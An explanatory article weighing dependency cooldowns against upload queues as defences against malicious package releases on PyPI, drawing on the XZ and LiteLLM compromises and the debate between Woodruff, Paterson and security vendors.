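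William Woodruff, who helped build PyPI's attestations, made the best-known estimate of how much cooldowns help. He reviewed ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them. He estimated that a cooldown would reduce exposure by 80–90% (summarised in Brockmeier 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

That estimate covers only ten prominent attacks and leaves out any that nobody has noticed. One of the ten, a backdoor in the compression software XZ, remained hidden for about five weeks in early 2024, so a week's wait would not have been enough. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting does little against malicious code that stays hidden longer than the cooldown. Sonatype sells a product that blocks suspicious releases, but the objection is correct.

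The right cooldown length depends on how long malware usually survives. PyPI uses three days as its example, and GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited three days by default since July 2026. Datadog says one week is commonly recommended. PyPI's slowest response to a report in 2025 took four days, so even then a one-week cooldown would have left three days for someone to notice the malware.

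### Does waiting only delay discovery?

Critics of cooldowns argue that if everyone waits to install new releases, nobody will be first to discover an attack. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects on moral grounds that people who wait rely on others to install the malware and suffer the consequences. He argues that a whole community's security shouldn't depend on this.

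On the discussion site Lobsters, Woodruff replied in carlana's thread about the essay that people who use cooldowns rely mostly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He cited Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that scanning companies had detected, and said that detection did not require any victims. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to adopt a cooldown.

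The March attack on LiteLLM only partly supports him. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how Callum McMahon, a developer, traced the problem to LiteLLM 1.82.8 after his computer ran out of memory and stopped responding. The malicious code had a bug that made it endlessly start copies of itself. McMahon published his findings, which spread within the hour. PyPI's advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, credits him with reporting the problem.

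Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says that the company's automated tools detected and blocked the compromised versions within seconds. If so, Sonatype's customers were protected long before everyone else, because PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. Scanning protects the wider public only when the scanner's owner reports the malware to the index.

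Security companies have done better since. A researcher at Upwind reported the October release of LiteLLM, and SafeDep's scanner flagged both malicious versions of agent-framework. These companies examine new uploads whether or not anyone else installs them, so cooldowns would not have slowed them. If everyone waited to install new releases, there would be no accidental discoveries like McMahon's, which matter most when scanners miss a malicious release.

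Datadog warns that attackers may also adapt by delaying the harmful behaviour until the waiting period is over. The delay could fool a researcher who runs a package for a few minutes, but a scanner that reads the code might still notice the harmful behaviour.

### Upload queues

Paterson would rather have the index impose the delay. With an upload queue, PyPI would accept a new release but hold it for a fixed time before most people could install it. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the project's maintainers would get a notice of the pending release. A stolen publishing token would be less useful because the thief could not reach users immediately.

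Such a notice could have helped LiteLLM in October. The malicious version came out at 4:39 a.m. Pacific time, so a one-day queue would have given staff a full working day to see a release that none of them had started.

Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers used to it. One commenter on Brockmeier's article, who maintains small libraries and uses them in other projects, said that a new feature can require changes to three or four interdependent packages, and that with a queue the developer might have to wait for each in turn. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April 2026. Cooldowns need no change to the index, so users can adopt them now.

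### Late security fixes

A cooldown also delays security fixes. During the wait, attackers can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who have not updated. A commenter on Brockmeier's article argues that language models have made this much faster, so users of web software need fixes immediately.

Others in the discussion thought the urgency was exaggerated. Many reported flaws cannot be exploited in a given set-up because another part of the system blocks the attack. Some flaws let malware spread by itself and need fixing within minutes, but for many others a week's delay is a modest risk unless the organisation is an attractive target.

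Update tools can exempt security fixes from a cooldown. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, do this by default. In uv, users can set a different cooldown for a single package, and in pip they can set it to zero for one command. PyPI advises users with a cooldown to also scan their installed packages for known flaws, so that they know when to make an exception.

Attackers could use the exception to skip the wait by passing off a malicious release as a security fix. Commenters noted that anyone can request a public vulnerability record, but that doing so draws attention to the release, which most attackers would want to avoid.

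Cooldowns protect against malicious updates but delay security fixes, and the balance between the two depends on the machine. On a researcher's laptop that accepts no connections from outside, a flaw in a library is often hard for attackers to reach, while a malicious update can read every key on the machine. A week's cooldown adds little risk there. An AI gateway on the public internet is more exposed to newly published flaws, so its operators need to read security notices daily and install urgent fixes by hand, specifying the exact version.
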